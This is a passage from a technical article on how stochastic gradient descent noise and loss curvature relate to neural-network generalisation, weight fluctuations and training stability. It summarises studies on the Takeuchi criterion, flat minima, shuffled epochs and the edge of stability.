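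Once we have estimated H and G, we could also calculate the sandwich directly and draw from the corresponding Gaussian without running SGD. SGD has an advantage when the subsample is small. With one parameter and a curvature estimate ĥ, the continuous-time rule gives a variance of G/(nĥH), where G and H come from the full dataset. The direct formula gives Ĝ/(nĥ²), where Ĝ is also an estimate. If ĥ is 10% too low, the variance from SGD is about 11% too high, while the variance from the direct formula is about 23% too high even if Ĝ is exact.

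Neither approach is practical with full matrices for large networks. With a million parameters, H has 10¹² entries and takes about 4 terabytes in single precision. Wang and colleagues suggest low-rank or diagonal approximations as future work. A diagonal preconditioner would fit in memory, but it has only d adjustable numbers, whereas the target covariance has d(d + 1)/2, so it generally can't reproduce the correlations between parameters.

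## Predicting the generalisation gap of image classifiers

The generalisation gap is the difference between a fitted model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data, which is usually lower. It depends on the same two matrices, H and G, as the spread of SGD. In 1976, Kei Takeuchi showed that near a minimum the average gap is approximately tr(H⁻¹G)/n, even for models that may be misspecified. The Takeuchi information criterion adds this correction to the training loss to compare models fairly. Many attempts to predict the gap of neural networks use only the curvature H, and the formula suggests that they should often fail because they leave out G.

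### Where the criterion comes from

The gap at the fitted parameter is L(θ̂) − Lₙ(θ̂), where L is the expected loss and Lₙ the training loss. Adding and subtracting the losses at θ⋆ splits it into three parts:

L(θ̂) − Lₙ(θ̂) = [L(θ̂) − L(θ⋆)] + [L(θ⋆) − Lₙ(θ⋆)] + [Lₙ(θ⋆) − Lₙ(θ̂)].

L(θ̂) − L(θ⋆) is the loss from estimating θ⋆ imperfectly. It is about ½(θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ⋆), and the error θ̂ − θ⋆ has the sandwich covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, so its average is ½tr(H · H⁻¹GH⁻¹)/n = tr(H⁻¹G)/(2n). Lₙ(θ⋆) − Lₙ(θ̂) is the amount by which fitting lowers the training loss. The training loss has nearly the same curvature H, so this part has the same average. L(θ⋆) − Lₙ(θ⋆) averages to zero because θ⋆ doesn't depend on the sample. Hence

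average gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹G)/n.

Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) use the same decomposition in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, although the formula in their main text leaves out the division by n.

If the model is correct, G = H, so tr(H⁻¹G) equals the number of parameters d and the gap is d/n, the correction in the better-known Akaike information criterion. If the model is wrong, tr(H⁻¹G) acts as an effective number of parameters. In the earlier mean-fitting example, where H = I and the data have variances 4 and 0.25, the average gap is exactly 4.25/n, while counting parameters gives 2/n. In the single-slope logistic example, the gap is 0.80/n, 1.00/n or 1.40/n depending on the true probabilities, although the curvature is the same in all three cases.

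The criterion estimates the average gap over datasets, and the gap on a single dataset can be far from that average. With 1,000 Gaussian examples in the mean-fitting problem, the average gap is 0.004, but L(θ⋆) − Lₙ(θ⋆) has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Much of this variation cancels when we compare similar models on the same data, which is how people mostly use the criterion.

### The gap and the spread of SGD

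The same trace sets the total spread of plain SGD, tr(Σ) = (η/2b)tr(H⁻¹G). Combining the two formulas gives

average gap ≈ (2b/(ηn)) tr(Σ).

In principle, then, we could estimate the gap from the path of a long run without computing H. But the flattest directions often contribute most to the trace, and they take longest to reach their stationary variance. A run on a fixed dataset also reflects the gradient noise on the training examples, which can be much smaller than the noise on new examples.

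The link between tr(Σ) and the gap doesn't mean that SGD's movement causes the gap. Halving the step size halves tr(Σ), but tr(H⁻¹G) stays the same as long as SGD remains near the same minimum. With a preconditioner, the gap is proportional to tr(P⁻¹Σ) instead of tr(Σ), so tr(Σ) isn't comparable between optimisers.

SGD's movement around the minimum raises the training loss and the test loss by nearly the same amount, about (η/4b)tr(G), so it hardly changes the gap. In the mean-fitting example with n = 1,000 and η/b = 0.01, estimation error adds 0.002 to the test loss and movement adds 0.011. If we cut the step size to a tenth, their total falls from 0.013 to 0.003, while the gap stays at 0.004. A drop in test loss after a step-size cut is therefore not evidence of a smaller gap.

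### The case for flat minima

The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back at least to a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues revived it in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) to explain why networks trained with large batches did worse on new data than networks trained with batches of roughly 32 to 512. They found that large batches led to sharp minima and small batches to flat ones, and attributed the difference to gradient noise. According to *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), the gap in performance on new data seemed to persist even when training continued until the loss stopped improving, and small batches took the weights further from their starting point.

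These observations are correlations, and other work has changed the batch size without the loss in accuracy. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes experiments in which the gap came from too few updates and disappeared when the number of updates was adjusted. It also reports training on ImageNet, a large image dataset, with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. That method used a warm-up period and raised the step size in proportion to the batch size, which keeps the temperature η/b constant.

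Flatness alone does not determine the generalisation gap, because curvature also affects how far the training minimum lies from the test minimum θ⋆. The usual intuition treats this distance as fixed, so that sharper minima have higher test loss. The gradient ξ of the training loss at θ⋆ has covariance G/n and shifts the training minimum by −H⁻¹ξ, which is smaller in sharper directions. This shift raises the test loss by ½ξᵀH⁻¹ξ and lowers the training loss by the same amount, so the expected gap is tr(H⁻¹G)/n. With G fixed, a sharper minimum has a smaller gap. With G = cH, the gap is cd/n at any sharpness. Flatness can predict a small gap only if, across the networks we compare, G grows faster than H as minima get sharper.

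Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017). A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's predictions unchanged. This divides the curvature along the incoming weights by four and multiplies the curvature along the outgoing weights by four. By repeating this, we can make tr(H) as large as we like without changing the generalisation gap.

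### The criterion under a change of coordinates

Suppose we write θ as a smooth invertible function of new parameters φ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂θ/∂φ at the minimum. By the chain rule, each example's gradient becomes Jᵀ∇ℓ. The Hessian of the expected loss gains a term involving the second derivatives of θ, but that term multiplies the mean gradient, which is zero at the minimum. So the new matrices are JᵀHJ and JᵀGJ, and

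(JᵀHJ)⁻¹(JᵀGJ) = J⁻¹(H⁻¹G)J.

The trace of J⁻¹(H⁻¹G)J equals the trace of H⁻¹G, so the criterion doesn't depend on the coordinates, unlike tr(H), tr(G) and SGD's total spread.

ReLU rescaling also makes H singular, because H has a zero eigenvalue along any path on which the predictions stay the same. Each example's gradient has no component along such a path, so G is zero there and we can leave the direction out of the trace. Directions with small but nonzero curvature are more of a problem, because a little noise in them can dominate tr(H⁻¹G).

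### The first test on neural networks

Thomas and colleagues knew of no earlier experimental test of the criterion on deep networks. They trained the five kinds of small image classifier described earlier on shrunken images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The standard network with one hidden layer has about 4,200 parameters. They varied the step size, the batch size (64 or 512) and the number of training examples (between 5,000 and 50,000). All combinations would make 450 runs. Training lasted 750,000 steps, with measurements every 75,000.

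The curvature of these networks is close to zero in most directions. Thomas and colleagues therefore discarded every eigenvalue of H below a thousandth of the largest one and inverted H on the remaining subspace. A lower cut-off sometimes gave very noisy estimates, and a higher one gave estimates that were much too small.

When the criterion was plotted against the measured gap, the points for all these models lay close to a line, whereas tr(H) correlated with the gap much more weakly. This comparison is based on the plots, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient. It also somewhat favours the criterion, because the criterion includes the number of training examples, which varied tenfold, and tr(H) does not.

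The close alignment of G and H in these networks, described earlier, helps explain the result. If G = cH on the k directions kept, the criterion is kc/n, so the important quantity is the scale c, which H doesn't determine.

In a more controlled experiment, they trained a network with one hidden layer on 2,000 SVHN images, using three random seeds per setting. They first varied the hidden layer from 8 to 100 units. Counting parameters predicts that the gap will grow about twelvefold over this range, but the measured gap followed the Takeuchi criterion more closely. They then fixed the hidden layer at 70 units and replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones, which left the parameter count unchanged. The criterion again matched the gap better than the parameter count or the network's sensitivity to its inputs did.

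To save computation, Thomas and colleagues also tried tr(F⁻¹G), which did almost as well, and the ratio tr(G)/tr(F), which needs no matrix inverse. The ratio worked best for large gaps and tended to overestimate small ones. If G = cF, the ratio is simply c, so it leaves out the factor k/n. (The paper's explanation multiplies the ratio by the number of parameters, but that factor cancels.)

Unlike the exact trace, these approximations depend on the choice of coordinates. For H = diag(1, 0.1) and G = I, tr(H⁻¹G) = 11 and tr(G)/tr(H) = 1.8. If we measure the second parameter in units ten times as large, the exact trace is still 11, but the ratio becomes 9.2. If we instead measure the first parameter in units a hundred times as large, the cut-off removes the flat direction and the estimate falls from 11 to 1. Dinh's objection therefore applies in part to the approximations, but not to the criterion.

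### What the test data contribute

In all these experiments, Thomas and colleagues computed H and G from test data. This follows the theory, which defines both matrices by the true data distribution. Training data would give nearly the same matrices for models with many examples per parameter, but not for networks that fit almost every training example.

Consider a binary classifier that gives probability 0.999 to the correct label of every training example. Each example's weight is 0.000001 in G, where it equals the squared residual, and about 0.001 in H. The ratio of G to H is therefore about 0.001, and the gap predicted from the training data is almost zero. Now suppose the classifier is equally confident on new data but wrong on 10% of it. The average weight in G rises to about 0.1 while the weight in H doesn't change, so the ratio rises to about 100. The loss rises from 0.001 to 0.69.

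The confident mistakes that raise the test loss also enlarge G, so some correlation between the gap and a criterion computed from test data is almost inevitable. The experiments show that noise and curvature together describe a gap much better than curvature alone, but not that we can predict a gap in advance. With labelled test data, we could just measure the test loss. Naganuma and colleagues' literature review mentions a 2024 proof by Michael Gastpar and colleagues that, when models have many more parameters than examples, no bound based only on training data can be tight for every learning algorithm and data distribution.

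### Networks with millions of parameters

Naganuma and colleagues tested the criterion on more than 5,000 trained models with 12 architectures, the largest of which was VGG-16, with about 134 million parameters. Storing the exact Hessian would take about 200 terabytes of memory even for their ResNet-8, a much smaller network. They therefore used approximations for the larger networks, mainly the trace ratio and a version that keeps only the diagonals of the matrices, and computed these from validation data.

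The table gives the rank correlation between each estimate and the measured gap, across models with the same architecture and data but different training settings. A correlation of 1 means the estimate ranks the models in the same order as the measured gap, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse. TinyMNIST is a smaller version of MNIST. Skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer.

| Network | Data | Parameters per example | tr(F⁻¹G) | tr(G)/tr(F) |
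|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | TinyMNIST | 0.09 | 0.53 | −0.46 |
| 3 layers | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | −0.62 | −0.63 |
| 3 layers, skip connections | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.26 | −0.19 |
| 3 linear layers, skip connections | TinyMNIST | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 6 layers | MNIST | 2.5 | – | 0.88 |
| Simple convolutional | MNIST | 269 | – | 0.92 |
| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-10 | 123 | – | 0.91 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 3,358 | – | 0.90 |
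| ResNet-8 | CIFAR-100 | 123 | – | 0.97 |

The ratio ranks the large networks very well. On these networks, Naganuma and colleagues found no correlation between the gap and tr(H), tr(F) or tr(G) alone, which is good evidence against the simplest flatness measure. However, the exact criterion did poorly on several of the small networks where they could compute it. In the 2-layer network, which copies a design by Thomas and colleagues, the exact trace correlates only moderately with the gap, and the ratio's correlation has the wrong sign. Pooling many datasets and training-set sizes, as the earlier study did, is an easier test than ranking models that differ only in their training settings.

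Naganuma and colleagues attribute the pattern to the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model in its parameters. They argue that this regime restores the conditions of the classical derivation, including a unique minimum, and use the number of parameters per example as a rough indicator of whether a network is in it. But a linear model with more parameters than training outputs usually has infinitely many exact fits, so its minimum isn't unique. The linear network with skip connections also has only 0.02 parameters per example, yet its correlation is 0.93. Near-linearity may matter, but the ratio of parameters to examples doesn't establish it, and the large networks also differ from the small ones in data, batch size and depth.

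They also cite the 2022 scaling laws of Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues to suggest that today's large models lie in the favourable range. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 20 training tokens per parameter for language models, or 0.05 parameters per token, which is closer to the ratio in the small networks in the table.

They applied the criterion to a search for good settings of ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, using it to decide which training runs to stop early. The search kept the best candidate, whereas a search based on validation loss ended with the third best. This was only one search on one problem, and their models used neither batch normalisation nor data augmentation, which are both common in practice.

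### Rankings without test data

A benchmark that shares an author with that study gives a much less favourable result. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. They computed dozens of candidate measures without using any test images. To score a measure, they grouped runs that differed in only one setting. In each group, they subtracted the share of pairs the measure ordered wrongly from the share it ordered correctly, then averaged the results over groups.

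| Measure | Ordinary test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Takeuchi term, diagonal version | −0.008 | 0.156 |
| tr(H) | 0.034 | 0.169 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.194 | 0.143 |

On ordinary test images, the Takeuchi term ordered pairs no better than chance. Adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in loss per unit of parameter change over several sizes of change, scored highest of all the measures. Its score of 0.194 means that it ordered only about 60% of pairs correctly.

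The Takeuchi term's correlation with the gap was near zero on average, but it was 0.32 among runs that differed in step size and −0.23 among runs that differed in weight decay. We would expect the negative value if G came from training data, because weight decay stops a network from fitting its training set so closely, which leaves more gradient noise there while reducing the gap. The correlation for training loss reverses in the same way, and is −0.32 across weight decay. The criterion may also fail partly because it predicts a difference in loss, while the gaps for corrupted images are differences in accuracy.

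Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to pick one run, aiming for a small gap on corrupted or perturbed images. On a scale from 0 for the best run to 1 for the worst, the best sharpness measure scored 0.132, validation accuracy 0.178 and random choice 0.394. The intervals for sharpness and validation accuracy overlap widely. Flatness, measured as sensitivity to a finite step, therefore gives some information about generalisation, but the evidence that it is a better guide than validation accuracy is weak.

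### Noise measured throughout training

If the gradient noise on the training set vanishes by the end of training, we can use the noise from earlier steps. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) writes the generalisation gap at time t as an integral of the trace of the training-set gradient covariance over all earlier times, divided by n − 1. The integral discounts earlier noise exponentially, at a rate that can change during training.

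Estimating a mean shows how this relates to the Takeuchi criterion. Take the loss ½h(z − θ)², so that the curvature is h, and follow gradient flow from a fixed starting point. If the data have variance v, the noise is G = h²v. The average gap at time t is then

(hv/n)(1 − e^(−ht)),

which matches the integral when the discount rate equals h. The gap starts at zero, since a parameter chosen without the data can't overfit, and rises to hv/n, which is G/(nH). In a network that eventually fits every example, G goes to zero, but the integral still includes the noise that the network absorbed on the way.

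Other recent work bounds the gap instead of estimating it. Let I be the mutual information between the trained parameters and the dataset, which measures how much the parameters reveal about the training examples. If the loss has tails no heavier than a Gaussian of standard deviation R, the average gap is at most √(2R²I/n). For plain SGD, the mutual information can be very large or infinite, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) extends a method that avoids this problem by adding Gaussian noise to the parameters' path only in the proof, leaving the algorithm unchanged.

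The imaginary noise reduces how much the parameters reveal about the dataset, and it does this best when it is large in the directions where the real gradients vary most. But the proof must also account for the difference in loss between the noisy parameters and the real ones, which is greatest in directions of high curvature. The bound therefore depends on both gradient noise and curvature, like the criterion. Earlier bounds of this kind fixed the imaginary noise before training, while Partohaghighi lets its covariance depend on earlier SGD steps, which generally adds an extra term. The result is theoretical, and it is not known how tight the bound would be for a large network.

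Curvature also appears in the bound that *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives for transformers, the architecture behind language models. The bound increases with sharpness, but it also depends on several other factors, including how much deviation is allowed from an exact mathematical construction. The fully analytic version has large constants and grows very quickly with problem size, so the paper also uses a version that estimates the worst part empirically.

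*On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) avoids large matrices by measuring the information in a network's predictions instead of its weights. The thesis compares the resulting bounds with the measured gap of ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, after further training on CIFAR-10. The bounds are non-vacuous, meaning they rule out some otherwise possible gaps, and computing them does not require H or G.

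## Weight fluctuations in trained neural networks

If G is roughly proportional to H, as measurements on small image classifiers suggest, the weights of a trained network should fluctuate equally in every direction. We can check this by recording the weights at every step late in training. In the best-known measurement of this kind, the weights instead fluctuated most along the directions of highest curvature.

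### Larger variance along steeper directions

In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020), a preprint of a 2021 journal article, Feng and Tu trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to classify MNIST digits, using a batch size of 50 and a step size of 0.1. Once the loss was falling only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for ten epochs. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the weights varied most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on.

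The first component was a steady drift that mostly scaled up the network's outputs, which keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss. The other components looked like random motion, and about 35 of them accounted for more than 90% of the remaining variance.

To measure flatness, Feng and Tu moved the weights along each component and found the width F of the region where the loss stays below e times its minimum. The variance fell roughly as F⁻⁴, and since the curvature is proportional to 1/F², the variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature. If G were proportional to H, the variance wouldn't depend on curvature, and if the noise were equal in every direction, the variance would be inversely proportional to curvature. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls the result counter-intuitive, because we would expect more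 movement where the loss is flatter.

Feng and Tu found the same pattern in deeper and convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10, and with momentum and Adam.

### Too little time to settle

Displacements decay over about 1/(ηh) steps. Feng and Tu argue that this decay is slow late in training, because the curvature shrinks along with the loss. Over a short enough period, the restoring force has little effect, and the weights follow a random walk whose variance depends only on the noise.

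Over a window of T steps, the variance of a random walk around its own average is about T/6 times the variance of one step. In direction i, this gives

variance ≈ (η²T/6b) Gᵢᵢ.

If G = cH, this variance is proportional to the curvature. It equals the stationary variance (η/2b)Gᵢᵢ/hᵢ when hᵢ = 3/(ηT). In much flatter directions, the variance over T steps is smaller than the stationary variance. Feng and Tu's more detailed theory, which treats each mini-batch as having its own randomly shifted loss surface, also predicts a variance proportional to the curvature. The measured variance grew roughly as the square of the curvature, so slow relaxation explains why the variance increases with curvature but not why it increases so steeply.

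### Shuffled epochs

The derivation of the Lyapunov equation assumed independent noise at each step. But training usually runs in epochs that use every example once in random order, which makes the noise at different steps negatively correlated. Kühn and Rosenow (2023) work out the consequences in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

Let M = n/b be the number of batches per epoch, and suppose the weights hardly change during an epoch. The batch gradients then average to the full gradient, so the M noise terms sum to zero. For the variance of their sum to be zero, any two of them must have correlation −1/(M − 1). Two steps that are k apart belong to the same epoch with probability (M − k)/M, so for k between 1 and M their correlation is

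−(M − k)/(M(M − 1)).

With 1,000 batches per epoch, the correlation between the noise at two different steps is at most about 0.001 in magnitude. But the sum of one step's correlations with all earlier and later steps is exactly −1, which cancels the variance of the noise term. The long-run covariance, which belongs on the right side of the Lyapunov equation when noise is correlated, is therefore zero. The usual equation still works in steep directions because displacements there decay well within an epoch, before the correlations have much effect.

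In a very flat direction, the weights follow a random walk that returns to its starting point at the end of each epoch. The average variance of such a walk is about M/6 times the variance of one step, or (η²M/6b)Gᵢᵢ. This has the same form as the window formula with M in place of T, but here it is the true stationary variance, and a longer run won't increase it. If momentum keeps a fraction m of the previous step, we divide by (1 − m)². The flat and steep formulas agree at

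h_cross = 3(1 − m)/(ηM).

If G = cH, the variance is the same in all directions where the curvature exceeds h_cross, and proportional to the curvature in flatter ones. h_cross rises as the step size η falls, so on a fixed dataset, a small enough η puts the curvature in every direction below h_cross, and the variance scales with η² instead of η. The average of the iterates over whole epochs also no longer has the sandwich covariance around θ̂, because the noise cancels.

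### A test with a control

Kühn and Rosenow tested this on LeNet, a convolutional network with about 137,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 until it fitted every training image. They then ran 20 more epochs with a step size of 0.0007, m = 0.9 and 1,000 batches per epoch, and measured the variance along the 5,000 eigenvectors of H with the highest curvature. The predicted crossover is at a curvature of 0.43, and only 35 of these eigenvectors have a curvature above that.

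The noise correlations, averaged over the 5,000 directions, closely followed the formula. The weight variance was roughly constant for curvatures above the crossover, and for smaller curvatures it grew as the curvature to the power 1.08. The noise variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.07, which explains why the exponent for the weight variance isn't exactly 1.

When Kühn and Rosenow drew examples with replacement, the correlations disappeared and the variance stayed constant down to much lower curvatures. The variance still fell in the flattest directions, but the cap on the correlation time was about ten times higher. We would expect this from the length of the window. They subtracted the average drift, which halves the variance of a random walk to T/12 times that of a step, and with T = 20M this is ten times M/6. The control is strong evidence that shuffling causes most of the effect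 in this network.

Shuffling probably matters in Feng and Tu's network too. With their step size and 1,200 batches per epoch, it limits the variance in directions with curvature below 0.025, while a ten-epoch window alone would limit it only in directions with curvature below 0.0025.

The choice of directions also affects the exponent. PCA picks out directions in which the weights happened to move a lot during the window, which exaggerates differences in variance. Kühn and Rosenow demonstrate this with simulated SGD in 2,500 dimensions, with equal curvature and equal noise everywhere. After 12,000 steps, PCA shows strongly unequal variances that don't exist. They also analysed one layer of LeNet both ways:

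| Weights | Directions | Variance grows as curvature to the power |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, 2,500 weights (Feng and Tu) | PCA | about 2 |
| LeNet, first layer, 450 weights | PCA | 1.54 |
| LeNet, first layer, 450 weights | eigenvectors of H | 1.02 |
| LeNet, all weights, below the crossover | eigenvectors of H | 1.08 |
| ResNet-20, all weights, below the crossover | eigenvectors of H | 0.82 |

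PCA thus raises the exponent by half in a network where the true relation is linear.

Shuffling also reduces the predicted excess loss from the noise, which over the 5,000 directions is 62% lower than it would be if the variance were equal in all of them. Each flat direction contributes little to the loss, but there are thousands of them, so their contributions add up.

Shuffling isn't the only possible cause. In *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023) derive larger variance along steeper directions in a two-layer linear network, mainly using batches drawn with replacement. In their model, the effect comes from the coupling between the layers and doesn't occur with a single layer.

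### When noise grows faster than curvature

The assumption that G is proportional to H may also be too simple. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) compared the two matrices in fully connected layers of trained image classifiers. Along the 1,000 steepest directions of a layer, the noise variance was close to a power of the curvature. The exponent was near 1 with squared loss but reached about 1.4 with cross-entropy.

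Logistic regression shows how this can happen. Suppose the model fits every training label and gives the wrong label a small probability q, which varies between examples. As with the confident classifier in the previous section, each example then has a weight of q² in G and about q in H:

H ≈ E[q xxᵀ] and G ≈ E[q² xxᵀ].

If the examples that determine one parameter have q = 0.1 and those that determine another have q = 0.01, the first parameter has about ten times the curvature but a hundred times the noise. If the curvatures differ only because the inputs differ in size, G and H stay proportional. We therefore expect G to scale as a power of H between about 1 and 2.

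Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result for neural networks. They match each example with a similar one from the next batch and find the smallest change in a layer's weights that has the same effect as swapping the two examples. The difference between the two gradients is roughly the example's own Hessian Hᵢ times that weight change. If these changes are about equally large in all directions, G is proportional to the average of Hᵢ², while H is the average of Hᵢ. Some examples have much larger curvature than others, and under cross-entropy the high-curvature examples' steepest directions also align better with those of H. When Zhang and colleagues gave every example the same leading curvature, the power for cross-entropy fell towards 1.

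If G grows as h^1.4, the Lyapunov equation predicts a variance that grows as h^0.4 in steep directions, and the shuffling formula predicts h^1.4 in flat ones. These effects and the distortion from PCA could together account for most of Feng and Tu's exponent of 2. However, the power differs between layers, and no single power fits the whole network.

### Directions with almost no curvature

Large networks have many directions in which H is zero or nearly zero. If hᵢ = 0 and Gᵢᵢ is positive, the Lyapunov equation has no solution, because nothing balances the noise. With independent batches, the variance along that direction grows by η²Gᵢᵢ/b at every step.

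If Gᵢᵢ is also zero, the weights stay where they started along direction i. This happens in linear regression with more parameters than examples. Any direction perpendicular to all the training inputs has neither curvature nor noise, because each example's gradient is a multiple of its input. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, therefore treat these directions separately and compute a stationary covariance only for the rest. This local analysis is not enough to describe movement along connected sets of minima.

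Small positive curvatures cause more difficulty in practice, because a stationary covariance exists but training may never reach it. The flattest of the 5,000 LeNet directions has a curvature of about 0.005. At the final step size, a displacement along it takes about 29 epochs to decay, which is longer than the whole measurement. The network has another 132,000 flatter directions. In some of them, weight decay supplies most of the restoring force, and a displacement takes on the order of a thousand epochs to decay.

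These directions also matter for the network's predictions. Removing the components of LeNet's weights along the 5,000 steepest directions lowers its test accuracy from 63% to 44%. Accuracy falls to the 10% expected from guessing only when about 7,000 directions are removed.

### Networks that fit every example

When a network fits every training example exactly under squared loss, G is zero at the minimum but H stays positive in many directions. Gross and colleagues show this for linear regression with more parameters than examples. The Lyapunov equation then gives Σ = 0, which is correct only if SGD is stable.

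Away from the minimum the noise returns, in proportion to the distance. Take a single parameter and standard normal inputs x, with labels that the model can fit exactly. A step on one example multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηx², so it multiplies the mean squared displacement by

E[(1 − ηx²)²] = 1 − 2η + 3η².

With one example per batch, the mean square displacement shrinks only if η < 2/3. With the full gradient, the limit is 2. For η between 2/3 and 2, single-example updates shrink the average displacement but increase the mean square, because occasional large inputs cause large overshoots. With b independent examples per batch, the limit is 2/(1 + 2/b), or about 1.67 for b = 10.

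Mulayoff and Michaeli found the exact limit for any number of parameters. Write Hᵢ for the Hessian of example i, and let p = (n − b)/(b(n − 1)), which is about 1/b for a large dataset. Near a minimum that fits every example, each step changes the second moment of the displacement from Σ to

(I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH) + pη²[mean(HᵢΣHᵢ) − HΣH].

SGD is stable in mean square if repeating this map doesn't make Σ grow. They reduce this condition to an eigenvalue formula for the largest stable step size and prove that a smaller batch never raises this limit. The same limit applies to an algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-batch step otherwise. The formula also covers minima where individual examples have nonzero gradients, as long as no example has negative curvature. As Jain and colleagues pointed out for least squares, G doesn't affect the limit, because it only sets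 how much noise enters.

Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that training with moderate batches is nearly as stable as full-batch training, but this depends on how much the Hessians vary between examples. In the earlier regression with 50 standard normal inputs, the step-size limit for batches of 10 is 0.33, a sixth of the full-batch limit. Coming within 10% of the full-batch limit requires batches of about 460. For batches of 10, the stationary variance is 44% above the small-step formula's value at a step size of 0.1, and it grows without bound as the step size approaches 0.33.

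### Noise that scales with the loss

Most networks lie between the extremes of constant noise and noise that vanishes at the minimum. If the size of the residuals is unrelated to the inputs, squared loss gives approximately G = 2L(θ)H, so the noise is proportional to the current loss. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) derives this proportionality, confirms it in experiments, and finds that it also seems to hold for cross-entropy. Feng and Tu also found that the noise was stronger away from the minimum and fell with the loss during training.

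With one parameter, we can solve the continuous-time equation for this noise exactly. The stationary density is proportional to

L(θ)^(−1 − b/(ηh)),

a power of the loss, whereas constant noise gives an exponential. The variance hardly changes. At ηh/b = 0.1, it is only about 5% above the Lyapunov value. Large deviations become much more common, however. Relative to the density at the minimum, the density where the loss has doubled is about 11 times what the Gaussian formula gives.

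When the noise is proportional to the loss, the time SGD takes to escape a minimum depends on a power of the ratio of the loss at the barrier to the loss at the minimum. With constant noise, the escape time grows exponentially with the barrier's height. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) compared the two kinds of noise in a two-parameter model, with 100 runs of 500 steps each. Noise that grew with the loss reproduced how often SGD escaped, while constant noise did not.

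### Heavy-tailed noise

Umut Şimşekli, Levent Sagun and Mert Gürbüzbalaban argued in 2019 that gradient noise in neural networks has such heavy tails that a distribution with infinite variance describes it better than a Gaussian. Such noise would have no finite covariance G, so the Lyapunov equation would not apply.

Zeke Xie, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama objected that this analysis had pooled the noise across parameters instead of measuring how it varied across batches. Pooling parameters with very different noise variances makes the noise look heavy-tailed, even if the noise in each parameter is Gaussian. When they measured the noise across batches, it was much closer to Gaussian.

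On a fixed dataset, there are only finitely many possible batches, so the gradient noise at given weights has finite variance, and G exists, as long as the batch gradients are finite. The noise can still be far from Gaussian when batches are small, and Gross and colleagues note that several studies have observed heavier tails. But heavy tails alone don't change Σ for a given G; this follows from the exact recursion. Heavy tails in the weights aren't evidence of heavy-tailed gradient noise, because noise that scales with the loss also produces them.

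### Training at the limit of stability

So far we have treated H as a fixed property of the minimum, but in neural networks it also depends on the step size. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that under full-batch training the largest curvature, h_max, rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there while the loss keeps falling. With mini-batches, h_max usually levels off at a lower value, and smaller batches or larger steps lower it further.

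The stability analysis suggests a reason. If V is the variance between examples of the curvature along the top eigenvector of H, Mulayoff and Michaeli's results require

h_max + pV/h_max ≤ 2/η.

h_max has to be lower when the examples' curvatures vary more or the batch is smaller. Wu, Wang and Su likewise prove in *The alignment property of SGD noise* that, under squared loss, stability limits the size of H at a minimum that fits all the data.

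Andreyev and Beneventano looked for the quantity that does settle at 2/η under mini-batch training. They call it batch sharpness and define it as the average of gᵀH_Bg divided by the average of ‖g‖², where g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the same batch's loss. In several image classifiers, it rose to about 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tried. Raising the step size mid-run caused a spike in the loss even though h_max was below both the old and new values of 2/η, so h_max can't have been limiting stability.

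Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the measurements. They state that once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a small margin, the mean squared gradient grows exponentially. In the one-parameter example with single-example batches, batch sharpness is E[x⁶]/E[x⁴] = 5, which exceeds 2/η for any step size above 0.4. But the mean squared gradient still shrinks during training for step sizes up to 2/3. Their margin is proportional to η, so we can make it negligible by scaling up the inputs and reducing the step size to match. The example then appears to contradict the theorem. A large batch sharpness means that a step overshoots on its own batch, but the next step uses a different batch.

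In another experiment, they replaced mini-batches of 16 with full-batch gradients plus artificial noise. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, or with variances taken from the diagonal of the mini-batch noise covariance, did not keep h_max well below 2/η. Randomly reweighting the examples did, because it varies the Hessian from step to step as well as the gradient. The H and G in the Lyapunov equation therefore don't contain enough information to predict where training settles, although they may still describe the fluctuations once it has settled. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tries to explain the remaining gap between h_max and 2/η.

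These experiments cover only image classification, mostly with squared loss and without momentum or Adam.

### Language models trained for one pass

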